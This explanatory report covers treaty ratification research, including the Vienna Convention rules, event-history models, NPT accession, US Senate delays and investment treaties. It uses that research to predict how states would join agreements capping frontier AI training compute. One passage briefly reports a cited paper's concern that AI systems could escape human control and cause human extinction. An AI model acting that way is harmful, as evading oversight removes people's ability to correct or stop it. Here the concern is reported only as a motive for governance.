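# What treaty ratification research predicts for international agreements on frontier AI

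## How a state becomes bound by a treaty, and what is asked of frontier AI agreements

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Governments have concluded thousands of them, on subjects such as arms, trade, human rights and pollution. Political scientists and lawyers have long studied which states join, how long they take, and whether members then behave differently. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits or oversight for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the large-scale training and research that produce them. Few such agreements exist, so most of the evidence on how one would fare has to come from treaties on other subjects.

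The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets out the rules for making treaties. States negotiated it to write down customs they already accepted as binding, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. The same rules apply to an agreement whether it is called a convention, a charter or a protocol, as long as the states that made it meant to create legal duties.

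### From negotiation to entry into force

Each government sends negotiators who carry "full powers", a document that authorises them to act for the state. (Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one.) When the talks end, the negotiating states adopt the text, which only settles its wording. All the states that took part in drafting must consent to adoption, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority picks another rule. A large conference could therefore adopt an AI convention against the wishes of the United States or China. The convention would not bind them, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent.

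Signature comes next. In routine treaties between two states, it is often the last step and is enough to bind them. In more important treaties, states usually sign subject to ratification, which means they approve the text and may go on to ratify the treaty, but have not yet accepted its obligations.

Article 18 obliges a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same obligation while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. This obligation is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty itself. Suppose a state signs a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs and then, before ratifying, trains one model above the cap. Whether it has breached Article 18 arguably depends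 on the purpose of the cap. One run would hardly defeat the aim of slowing the general growth of training, but it might permanently defeat the aim of preventing any model that powerful from existing. To cover the period before a treaty enters into force, drafters can use Article 25, which lets states apply all or part of the treaty provisionally, though by default a state can end that arrangement by giving notice that it will not join.

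The government then seeks approval for the treaty at home. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, ratification gives states time to win this approval and to pass the laws that give the treaty domestic effect. In political science, a "veto player" is any person or body whose consent a government needs before it can ratify, such as a legislature. Ratification is the international act that follows a vote in parliament, not the vote itself. For a treaty with many members, it normally means depositing a formal instrument with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed can usually join by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification.

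Even then the treaty may not be in force. Its text normally sets the condition for entry into force, typically a fixed number of ratifications, which sometimes must include a certain category of states. If the text sets no condition, all the negotiating states must first consent to be bound. This can take years. The Vienna Convention, for example, opened for signature in May 1969, and Britain deposited its ratification in June 1971, but the treaty did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN published its glossary in 1999.

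The condition for entry into force would be one of the harder clauses of a frontier AI treaty to write. If the treaty requires ratification by both the United States and China, either can block it for everyone. Requiring only a set number of ratifications, from any states, avoids this, but the treaty could then enter into force among states that train no frontier models. Once a treaty is in force for a state, Article 27 bars that state from citing its domestic law to justify not performing it.

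### Reservations, amendment and withdrawal

A reservation is a unilateral statement by which a state, when it signs or joins a treaty, excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A treaty may prohibit reservations, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Otherwise, a fellow member that raises no objection within twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation, which then reduces that member's duties towards the reserving state to the same extent. A stricter rule would probably matter for an AI agreement among a few powers. Every party must accept a reservation if a limited number of states negotiated the treaty and each consented only because it would apply in full to all the others.

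Treaties can be difficult to amend. Unless a treaty sets its own amendment procedure, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The old text still governs their relations with the other parties, so two versions of the treaty can be in force at once.

A party may withdraw from a treaty as the text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text has no withdrawal clause, a party generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Most drafters prefer to include a clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The texts deal mainly with a state that wants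 to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. For a cap on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and a party should be able to leave before an outsider catches up. That is short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 agreements. The drawback is that the remaining parties would have only four months' warning that a rival meant to resume training above the cap.

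### Depth, breadth, compliance and effectiveness

A treaty can have many members who all comply with it and still change nothing. Compliance means that conduct matches the rule, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the change that the rule itself causes, and depth is how far the rule requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a council sets a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour on a road where everyone drives at 80, compliance is total, but the limit has no depth and no effect because everyone would have driven at 80 anyway.

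If the council instead sets the limit at 50 and drivers slow down to 60, they all break the law, but the limit has reduced their speed by 20 kilometres an hour. A government or campaigner who judged the two limits by compliance would choose the one that had no effect.

Breadth is how many states, or what share of the relevant activity, an agreement covers. In AI, the two measures can differ widely. An agreement between two states might cover most frontier model training, while one among a hundred states that train no frontier models would cover none of it.

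Compliance is often easier to observe than effectiveness. Measuring effectiveness requires a comparison with how fast the same drivers would have gone if the council had done nothing, which nobody can observe. Most disputes in research on treaty effects are about how to estimate what states would have done without the treaty.

### Frontier AI and training compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program adjusts automatically as it works through training data, so engineers don't write the model's behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes models with hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and argues that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in conditions unlike its training.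 A treaty limit on models' capabilities would therefore be hard to check, and most drafters look for something easier to count.

Proposed agreements on frontier AI usually rely on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than a century to do that many. A thousand such chips running without interruption would need about a month and a half.

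Compute appeals to people who draft agreements because inspectors would have something physical to find. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a concentrated supply chain, whereas an idea for a better algorithm can be sent by email. An agreement can then set a numerical limit on compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that DeepSeek-R1 had already passed.

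Supporters of a compute cap admit that it has weaknesses. Finke also assumes a cap, but notes that even one set below the amounts developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Scher and colleagues agree that capability at a fixed amount of compute rises quickly over time, so they would restrict some research as well. They also concede that nobody knows at what scale of training dangerous abilities appear. A cap that looked cautious at signing might look far too high three years later, and the parties would want to lower it. Under the default rule on amendments, the lower cap would bind only the parties that accepted it. The agreement would need its own, quicker procedure for changes, and Scher and colleagues propose that a change require the consent of only a small number of parties.

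### Why anyone wants an agreement

One difficulty with each country regulating only its own companies is that the harm can reach other countries. Scher and colleagues list large-scale cyberattacks, new biological weapons, wars that begin because AI has weakened deterrence, and, most extreme, AI systems that escape human control and cause human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argue for a halt, so they are not neutral on the last risk, and experts differ widely on it. The case for an agreement doesn't rest on that risk alone, because cyberattacks can cross borders whether or not superintelligence is near.

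Competition is the other difficulty. A developer or state that holds back alone falls behind its rivals and removes little of the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Finke uses a similar American lead of around seven months. Both estimates of the American lead could soon be out of date, but the incentive to keep going would remain even if either were quite wrong.

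How hard this is to fix depends on what each side would do if it knew the other had stopped. If each would still race ahead, they are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs penalties large enough to make stopping the better choice. If each would stop too, and continues only because it doubts the other, they are in an assurance game, and an agreement might mostly need to give each side good information about the other. Public statements don't settle which case describes Washington and Beijing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 interview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised an understanding with China that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, and also insisted that American labs keep their lead.

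### The agreements on offer and the questions to put to them

Governments can make an agreement on frontier AI in roughly three ways. They can write a general convention open to many states, as the Council of Europe has done for AI. A few powerful states can adopt a strict limit, most likely on training compute, and press others to join, though so far this exists only in drafts such as the one by Scher and colleagues. Or governments can reach a non-binding understanding, which creates no obligation in international law and needs no ratification, such as the US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" that Berkowitz reported in September (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. States often use the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duty, yet the United Nations Treaty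 Collection counts the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between Britain and China, as a treaty.

Past treaties can help us judge which states would join any of these agreements, and in particular whether those that train frontier models would. They can also help us judge how quickly an agreement would take effect and whether it would change what states do. Speed matters because Britain waited more than eight years after ratifying the Vienna Convention for it to take effect, while Finke measures the American lead in AI in months. A treaty's effect is hard to measure because treaties tend to attract states that are already willing to do what they require, which researchers call a selection effect. Similarly, if only careful drivers sign a pledge to drive slowly, they will drive more slowly than everyone else even if the pledge changed nobody's driving.

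The last question is verification, or how parties check whether others are keeping an agreement. For AI, the first practical problem is that the chips that train a new model can also run an old one for customers. A government that cannot tell which of the two is happening in a rival's data centre has little reason to restrain itself.

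## Which states ratify treaties, and why

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has more members than any other arms control agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan remain outside it. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, but some states took decades to join. Three of the four absentees have nuclear weapons, so the treaty lacks some of the members that would matter most. A frontier AI agreement could also gain many members, but slowly and without the largest developers.

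*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) sorts explanations of who joins these treaties into five groups, which stress national security, pressure from other states, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. Nobody has yet settled which explanation is right, and several may be. Much of the evidence comes from one family of statistical models.

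### Estimating a state's chance of ratifying

Political scientists study how long states stay outside a treaty using event-history models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. In *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019) show how to build the data for these models. They took environmental treaties that were open to all states between 1972 and 2000, and made one record for each state, treaty and year in which the state could still have joined. A state's records for a treaty stop once it ratifies, or run to 2000 if it never does, so every year a state stays outside counts as evidence. Comparing members with non-members on a single date would lose this information, along with any change in a state's allies or government while it was deciding.

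From such records the researcher estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance that a state ratifies in a given year if it has not done so already. The standard formula is:

h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(βx)

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard at time t, x is a trait of the state, and β measures how strongly that trait is associated with ratification. The most common version, the Cox model, does not require the researcher to assume whether the baseline rises or falls over time.

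Suppose x is 1 for states that import all their advanced AI chips and 0 for the rest, and suppose the estimate of β is 0.4 (an invented number). The hazard for importers is then exp(0.4), or about 1.49, times the hazard for other states. If the others have an 8% chance of joining each year, importers have about 12%. After two years, 15% of the others and 23% of the importers would be members, rising to about 57% and 72% after ten years.

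The formula assumes that a trait multiplies the hazard by the same factor every year, which is often false. The estimate is also a correlation, so chip importers might join sooner because most of them are American allies, not because they import chips. Finally, these models cover only treaties whose text some governments agreed on, which matters a good deal for AI. If the United States and China never let negotiators finish a treaty capping compute, ratification data would not include that failure.

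### Shared aims and costs at home

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) divides governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers share a treaty's aims and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers share its aims weakly or not at all, but join because their neighbours have joined and staying out attracts criticism. The third group shares the aims but stays out, often because of obstacles at home such as a hostile legislature or a federal system. Simmons tested these ideas with event-history models of the main UN human rights treaties. Democracies tended to join sooner, and governments tended to follow others in their region.

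A treaty's list of members is therefore a poor guide to who supports it. The European Union would probably be a sincere ratifier of a general AI convention, because its AI Act already imposes duties on developers. The United States has often stayed out of treaties whose aims it shares. It is doubtful that it even shares the aim of a compute cap, given Bessent's insistence that American labs keep their lead.

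Hathaway (2007) argues in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* that governments decide whether to join a treaty based on the consequences they expect. These depend on whether anyone at home will enforce the treaty, and on what she calls collateral consequences, such as the reaction of foreign governments or investors. A democracy with a poor human rights record should therefore be more hesitant to join than a dictatorship with an equally poor record, because the democracy's courts and voters may hold it to the text. Hathaway tested this prediction on more than 160 countries over several decades and found that it broadly matched the pattern of ratifications.

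Hathaway's argument suggests that the United States would hesitate to accept a cap on training compute. It would have to change its conduct a great deal and enforce the cap against some of its largest companies under laws that its courts apply. Chinese courts are unlikely to hold the Communist Party to a treaty, so China could more easily accept a cap without outside checks. It would lose that advantage if foreign inspectors had access to its data centres. The argument therefore suggests that China would join a loosely checked agreement before the United States did, but it does not suggest the same for a well-checked one.

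China has its own sources of delay. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two-thirds vote that ratification needs in the US Senate with the Chinese process, in which the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies bargain and the leadership weighs the strategic consequences. Outsiders can count Senate votes, but they have much less evidence for judging how close Beijing is to a decision.

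### Ratification as a message

Dictatorships that torture have joined the UN Convention against Torture, and researchers disagree about why. Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) compared dictatorships and found that those allowing more than one party tended to torture more and to join more readily. He argues that where a dictator tolerates some opposition, people test how much he will allow, and the police torture some of them. The same opposition is strong enough to demand concessions, and joining a convention is an easy one to grant. Under a dictator who tolerates no opposition, fewer people defy him and nobody can ask for ratification.

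Hollyer and Rosendorff argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011) that ratification is a threat to the opposition, rather than a concession to it as in Vreeland's account. A dictator who joins the convention and keeps torturing runs a greater risk of prosecution if he ever loses power, so joining shows his opponents that he does not intend to lose it. Consistent with this, they found that authoritarian leaders who joined tended to stay in office longer. The instrument of ratification looks the same whether it is a concession or a threat.

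Neither account applies well to a compute cap, which would restrict a strategic industry but not change how a government treats its opponents. Both are more relevant to a general AI convention with articles on surveillance or policing. If an authoritarian government ratified such a convention early, other members would learn little about its intentions.

A government may also join a treaty to limit its own future choices. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010), Simmons and Danner studied which states accept a court that can try their citizens for war crimes. States with little risk of a case joined readily, as did some of those at highest risk, which had recent civil wars and weak courts. The states that held back tended to be high-risk ones with credible courts of their own. Simmons and Danner argue that governments with weak courts struggle to make peace with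 rebels who do not believe their promises. Their own judges cannot reassure the rebels, so they give power to judges they do not control.

China could have a similar reason to accept inspections. If the United States and China would each stop racing provided the other did, the country whose domestic law cannot reassure the other has the most to gain from outside verification. Hathaway argues that strong enforcement makes joining a treaty less attractive, while Simmons and Danner argue that it can be a reason to join. Which argument applies to China depends on whether its leaders want to persuade the United States that they have stopped, or want the United States to stop while they continue. The International Criminal Court is a discouraging precedent, since the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out.

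### Following other states

Governments also consider what other countries do when deciding whether to ratify. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) examined ratifications of global environmental treaties over several decades and found that the behaviour of other countries and a state's ties to international organisations mattered more than most of its domestic traits.

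Campbell and colleagues re-coded and extended these data, and tried to estimate which states influence which others. Their model covers 30,132 pairs of a state and a treaty, and allows one state's ratification to raise or lower another's chance of ratifying over the following three years. Once the model accounts for this influence, several standard predictors, including income per person and openness to trade, no longer have an effect. They found that influence is rare and occurs mostly between states with economies of similar size. For instance, Britain appears to influence France, and Iceland appears to influence Norway.

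Campbell and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the United States had not ratified the UN climate convention in 1992. In the model, Russia's chance of ratifying by 2000 falls from 85% to about 40%. Russia had no significant direct link to the United States, so most of the effect passes through other countries. If American ratification of an AI treaty had a similarly large effect, it would help AI diplomacy.

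The 40% figure deserves caution, though. Almost every state did join the climate convention, so the figure depends entirely on the model. Some of the links are also hard to believe. In one of the strongest, ratification by Kuwait makes ratification by Tajikistan less likely, and a search through more than 34,000 possible links will turn up some by chance. The model fits past ratifications far better than a standard model, but Campbell and colleagues claim only that it predicts later ones at least as well.

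The evidence on neighbours also conflicts. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas 2023) uses survival (event-history) analysis to study three treaties that restrict or ban weapons such as landmines and cluster munitions. Democracies and states in regions with many ratifiers were more likely to join, while states in dangerous surroundings delayed or stayed out. Campbell and colleagues report that states are less likely to ratify when others on their continent do, but their statistics support only the narrower claim that, in the uncommon cases where one state's ratification discourages another's, the two are often on the same continent. Karlas is the better guide for security treaties. Many of the states he describes as outside the three treaties possess the weapons in question, as is also true of the NPT.

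Imitation works differently when the large powers disagree. In *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (2013), Schneider and Urpelainen study the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on trade in genetically modified organisms that the European Union promoted and the United States opposed. They argue that each power uses its leverage over smaller states, whose decisions then depend on which of the two they rely on more. An AI treaty that Europe supported and the United States opposed could divide states along similar lines, as could a cap that China proposed and the United States rejected.

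Who proposes an agreement may affect which states support it. According to Peace Research Center Prague, the political scientist Tobias Risse found that democracies support controls on conventional weapons regardless of who initiates them, but support nuclear controls only when democracies lead. If governments come to see frontier AI as closer to nuclear weapons than to conventional ones, a Chinese proposal would be less likely to win support in Europe, Japan and Canada, whatever its terms.

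### Early and late members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT offers the closest parallel to a limit on frontier AI, because it required states to give up a technology that might decide a conflict with a rival. Way and Sasikumar, in *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), studied when and why countries joined. According to O'Mahoney's *The smiling Buddha effect* (2020), they considered a wide range of economic, security and political motives, including combinations of them. For example, a defence pact might change how a state in a dangerous region behaved, and a high need for energy might change how an industrialised state behaved. Karlas lists them among the researchers who found that an alliance with a superpower encouraged ratification and that military disputes discouraged it.

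Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, built a formal model of the same decision and tested it. In the model, the superpowers want to buy restraint from everyone else. A state with a local rival gains z from having the bomb when the rival does not, and pays c to build it. The superpowers offer a reward a for joining and threaten a penalty d for staying out. Leaving cheating aside, the state joins if:

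a ≥ z − c − d

A treaty gives every member the same reward, so one generous enough to win over the hardest cases would give all the others more than they need. If a nuclear bomb is worth 5 to a state, costs 3 to build, and staying out of the treaty brings a penalty of 1, a reward of 1 is enough to get that state to join. If a bitter rivalry raises the bomb's value to 9, the superpowers must offer 5. Verdier concludes that the superpowers give up the least by using a modest treaty for states that want little, private deals for those in the middle, and sanctions against the few that would demand too much. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified the Nonproliferation Treaty quickly because they gave up almost nothing. South Korea and Taiwan needed American pressure and protection before they would ratify, and India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out.

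He tested this with Cox models of up to 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. Nearly everyone joined in the end, so the results mostly concern timing. His final model gives these changes in the hazard of ratifying:

| Trait of the state or period | Change in hazard |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower, outside the Rio Pact | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the inter-American defence treaty | −57% |
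| Income per person, one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| US aid per person, one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

The coefficient for rivalry is −0.53, and exp(−0.53) is about 0.59, so a rivalry reduces the rate of joining by about 41%. The coefficient for a superpower's guarantee is +0.53, so in this model a state with both a rival and a protector joins about as fast as a state with neither. Richer and larger states joined later, as one would expect if they could more easily afford a weapons programme.

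These estimates are less certain than they look. In Verdier's first model, no measure of rivalry or protection had a statistically significant effect. They became significant after he added a variable for the Rio Pact, whose members joined late for reasons he says he cannot explain. The rivalry variable also fails the test for a constant effect over time, so the 41% is at best an average over three decades. The direction of the results is easier to trust, since other researchers have found the same for alliances and disputes.

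Slow-moving traits like these cannot explain why Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified in 1975 and 1976, because their wealth, rivals and alliances had hardly changed. O'Mahoney used newly available documents to show that their nuclear suppliers had begun to press them to ratify. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered officials not to pressure other countries over the treaty, and Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that the United States preferred it not to ratify, so that China would stay unsure of Japanese intentions. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Canada, which had no nuclear weapons, made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. The United States led Italy and Japan to believe that their nuclear supplies from it also depended on ratification. Japan had other concerns, including its talks with the international inspectorate, but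 O'Mahoney judges the suppliers' pressure crucial.

Advanced AI chips give a few governments the same kind of leverage. The United States designs most of them, Taiwan makes them, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and the Netherlands and Japan sell machines that chip factories need. If these governments allowed sales only to members of an agreement, states that wanted to build large data centres would have a strong reason to ratify. The threat would work less well on China, which has faced American export controls since 2022 and makes chips of its own. The Japanese case also suggests that a protector may prefer its ally to stay outside the agreement.

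In *Membership*, Kaplow (2022) doubts that American pressure explains the pattern over time. He argues that states joined the NPT when they believed it worked, which they judged by the number of members, the strength of inspections and enforcement, and the history of cooperation. Verdier's results contradict one part of this argument, since the number of members did not speed up ratification in his models. They are compatible with another part, since states that had not yet ratified did so at about half the rate of other years between 1977 and 1991, when the group of nuclear suppliers stopped meeting and inspections were weak. But those years differed from others in many ways, including the Cold War, and a variable that marks only the period cannot separate the effects of these differences.

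### Who would join an AI agreement, and in what order

We can start by applying Verdier's inequality to AI, with z as the advantage a state expects from having frontier models when its rival does not, and c as the cost of building them. In most countries the cost far exceeds any likely advantage, so the government would give up nothing by accepting a cap. The predictions below combine this reasoning with the other explanations. We infer them from treaties on other subjects, and nobody has estimated them from AI data.

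| State or group | General AI convention | Strict cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| States with no frontier developer | Early, apart from some with little interest | Early if members get access to chips or AI services, otherwise slowly |
| European Union | Early | Early, or soon after the United States |
| Britain, Canada and similar allies | Fairly early | After the United States, seldom before |
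| Chip-making states | Fairly early, with Taiwan a special case | After the United States, and only with security assurances |
| India | Late | Late or absent |
| China | Early if outside checks are weak | Only together with the United States |
| United States | Late or absent | Only together with China, and possibly not then |

South Sudan is an example of a state that can stay out of a treaty without wanting what the treaty bans. Some governments with no frontier developer would probably stay out of AI treaties because joining is not a priority for them. Their absence would do little harm until someone built a large data centre on their territory.

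The prediction for Europe is less certain than it looks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay the AI Act. They point out that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. If European governments believed that a cap would drive investment abroad, they would wait for the United States to accept the same terms.

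The explanations conflict most over the chip-making states. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection, which in Verdier's results speeds up ratification, and they would probably follow Washington in a split with Beijing. But their rival, China, is a major power. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises Risse's argument that states with a major-power rival tend to oppose arms control, because major powers shape the terms to restrict their rivals more than themselves. A cap that let the United States and China keep their existing models while freezing everyone else would be an example of such terms. Chip makers would also lose sales. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not join an ordinary UN treaty, and negotiators would need another way to bind the island, which manufactures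 most of the advanced chips.

India has rivalries with China and Pakistan and no security guarantee from a superpower, much as it did when it refused to join the NPT. It also objected that the treaty let some states keep the bomb while denying it to others. A cap that exempted existing American and Chinese models would invite the same objection.

The findings also conflict on whether to start by recruiting the states that would join most readily. If Kaplow is right that states look at total membership, a hundred early ratifications from countries with no frontier developer could help bring in more reluctant states. Verdier's results suggest that these ratifications would do little, and that the effort should go into private deals with states that could plausibly build frontier models. Campbell and colleagues find that states mostly influence others with economies of similar size, which also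 suggests that a hundred small ratifiers would do little to sway Washington or Beijing.

The NPT studies offer very little evidence about how the United States and China would act. Verdier left the five recognised nuclear powers out of his data because the treaty let them keep their weapons. In his model, those powers use rewards and penalties to get other states to accept restraint. Under a compute cap, the two leading AI powers would have to accept restraint in exchange for each other's, with no stronger state to reward or penalise them. Risse, whose work is more directly relevant, finds that rivalry between major powers does not much change their support for arms control, because it increases both the drawbacks of restraining themselves and the benefits of restraining the other side. On that evidence, hostility between the United States and China is not enough to rule out a cap, though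 it does not make one likely either.

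## Why states sign and then delay, or never ratify

The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later neither has ratified it.

A state may sign a treaty and not ratify it for any of four reasons, which a list of signatories doesn't distinguish. Approval at home may be slow, which is the only case where waiting helps. Otherwise, the government may never ask for approval, the legislature may refuse it, or the government may have signed without intending to ratify.

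American records give a rough idea of how common some of these are. Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015) counts 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's approval. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, and the country ratified about three-quarters of the 352. So presidents held back about one in eleven, and roughly one in six reached the Senate but had not been ratified by the time of the count.

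U.S. presidents held back the tobacco control convention instead of submitting it to the Senate. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging President Bush to submit it, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it either. Outright rejection is easier to see, as when the Senate voted down the UN disability convention in December 2012.

Signing without meaning to ratify is the hardest case to identify, because no government announces it. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, suggest that a leader may sign a treaty with many members expecting that others will not ratify it. The leader gets credit for signing and avoids blame when the treaty never takes effect. Some leaders also sign to influence politics at home. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and ratified none, and Haftel and Thompson report that an important motive was to make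 the domestic debate friendlier to foreign investors. Avoiding blame is harder when a treaty has only two members, since everyone can see who failed to ratify. This is a modest argument for starting a compute cap with the United States and China alone.

### What slows ratification at home

Haftel and Thompson studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, which 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect companies that invest abroad. Their terms vary little, so differences in speed probably come from the countries rather than the text. For each treaty, they counted the months from signature until both partners had ratified, then used event-history models to see which traits went with a longer wait. About half the treaties had both ratifications within two years, and nearly 80% were in force by 2007. France and Chad signed one in 1960 that was still not in force 47 years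 later.

One study scored each country's formal requirements for ratification from 0 to 3. A government scores 0 if it can ratify without its legislature, 1 if it needs a simple majority in one house, and 2 if it needs majorities in two houses. The United States scores 3 because it needs a supermajority. Each treaty received the higher of its partners' scores, because it can't take effect until the slower partner ratifies. A score one standard deviation above average reduced the rate at which treaties entered into force (the hazard) by more than 25%. The model predicts that almost all treaties with a score of 0 will be in force within five years, compared with about half of those with a score of 2.

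A broader index of veto players, which includes courts and regional governments, had a smaller effect: an increase of one standard deviation reduced the hazard by about 8%. Haftel and Thompson also predict that about 50% of treaties take effect within five years when constraints are one standard deviation below average, and only 25% when they are one standard deviation above. These predictions are hard to reconcile with the other results, because an 8% change in the hazard would normally produce a much smaller gap, and about 70% of the treaties in the sample took effect within five years. It seems safe to conclude that veto players slow ratification, but the size of the effect is unclear.

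Democracies ratified signed treaties slightly faster than other states, even though they tend to have more veto players. Haftel and Thompson think this is because a partner can see obstacles in an open political system before signing and drops the treaties that would fail, whereas obstacles in a closed system come as a surprise. The US Senate quickly approved an investment treaty signed with Russia in 1992, but the treaty then stalled in the Russian parliament over what a State Department official called "unspecified concerns" that were "impossible to anticipate". Allies and pairs of states that voted alike at the UN also ratified faster.

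Most of these factors would slow ratification of a compute cap. The United States and China are rivals, the United States has the hardest formal requirements on the scale, and China's politics are difficult to read from outside. Haftel and Thompson also expect more resistance at home to treaties that require larger changes, and an investment treaty requires far less change than a halt to frontier training. A cap would therefore probably take longer than the two-year median, unless leaders in both countries treat it as urgent.

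Legislators may also change their minds because of who else has signed. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) describe this as a signalling game. Domestic veto players don't know how serious a problem is, so they treat signatures from well-informed countries as evidence that it matters. In data on 126 environmental agreements, treaties were more likely to be ratified when the signatories included countries with a lot of general or issue-specific knowledge. But well-informed countries may also choose to sign better treaties, which legislatures would have approved anyway, and this weakens the evidence for signalling.

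The governments best informed about AI are probably those of the United States, China and Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models. If all three signed a cap, a legislator in Canada or Japan might well conclude that the danger is real. But an American senator might take China's signature as evidence that the terms favour China.

### The United States Senate

Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, a requirement examined in *The Good of Each of the Parts* (Beach 2021). If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. According to Yoo's *Rational Treaties*, in the summer of 2010 Obama could count on 59 votes from his own party for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. He needed eight more. The Senate approved the treaty that December. Haftel and Thompson attribute the delay to Republican strategy rather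 than worries about nuclear weapons.

Some treaties stall even when enough senators support them. President Clinton sent the Law of the Sea convention to the Senate in 1994. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama both listed it as a priority, and at times more than two-thirds of senators supported it, but the Senate never approved it. Kelley and Pevehouse explain such cases by opportunity cost, meaning the value of what the president and the Senate could otherwise do with the same time. A few opponents who cannot defeat a treaty can still take up days of debate, and Senate leaders would rather use that time for domestic laws that voters will notice.

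This leads to the odd prediction that a president whose party is strong in Congress should send fewer treaties to the Senate, because he has better uses for the time. Kelley and Pevehouse tested this with survival models and found that it held. When the president's party went from 35% to 50% of the seats, the predicted median wait before he submitted a treaty rose by nearly three years. The Senate was also slower in years without a presidential election, when it can pass more domestic legislation. It approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in years with no national election. Treaties that needed a new domestic law took about 40% longer to win approval.

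The predicted delays in years are probably too long for most treaties, because Kelley and Pevehouse calculated them for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, and human rights treaties spent over fifteen years longer in the Senate than environmental ones. A simpler comparison gives a smaller difference. In a given year, presidents submitted about 16% of waiting treaties when their party had a majority and 20% when it did not, a gap just short of statistical significance.

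The opportunity cost explanation fits a general AI convention better than a compute cap. Few voters would notice if such a convention sat in the State Department for ten years. A cap would be among the most prominent treaties in decades, and the companies it restricted would fight it openly, so the main obstacle would be finding 67 votes in the Senate. The cap would also need a domestic law to bind those companies, a requirement that Kelley and Pevehouse link to further delay. The Senate can still act quickly. In March 2003 the United States signed protocols to admit new members to NATO, and the Senate approved them in May.

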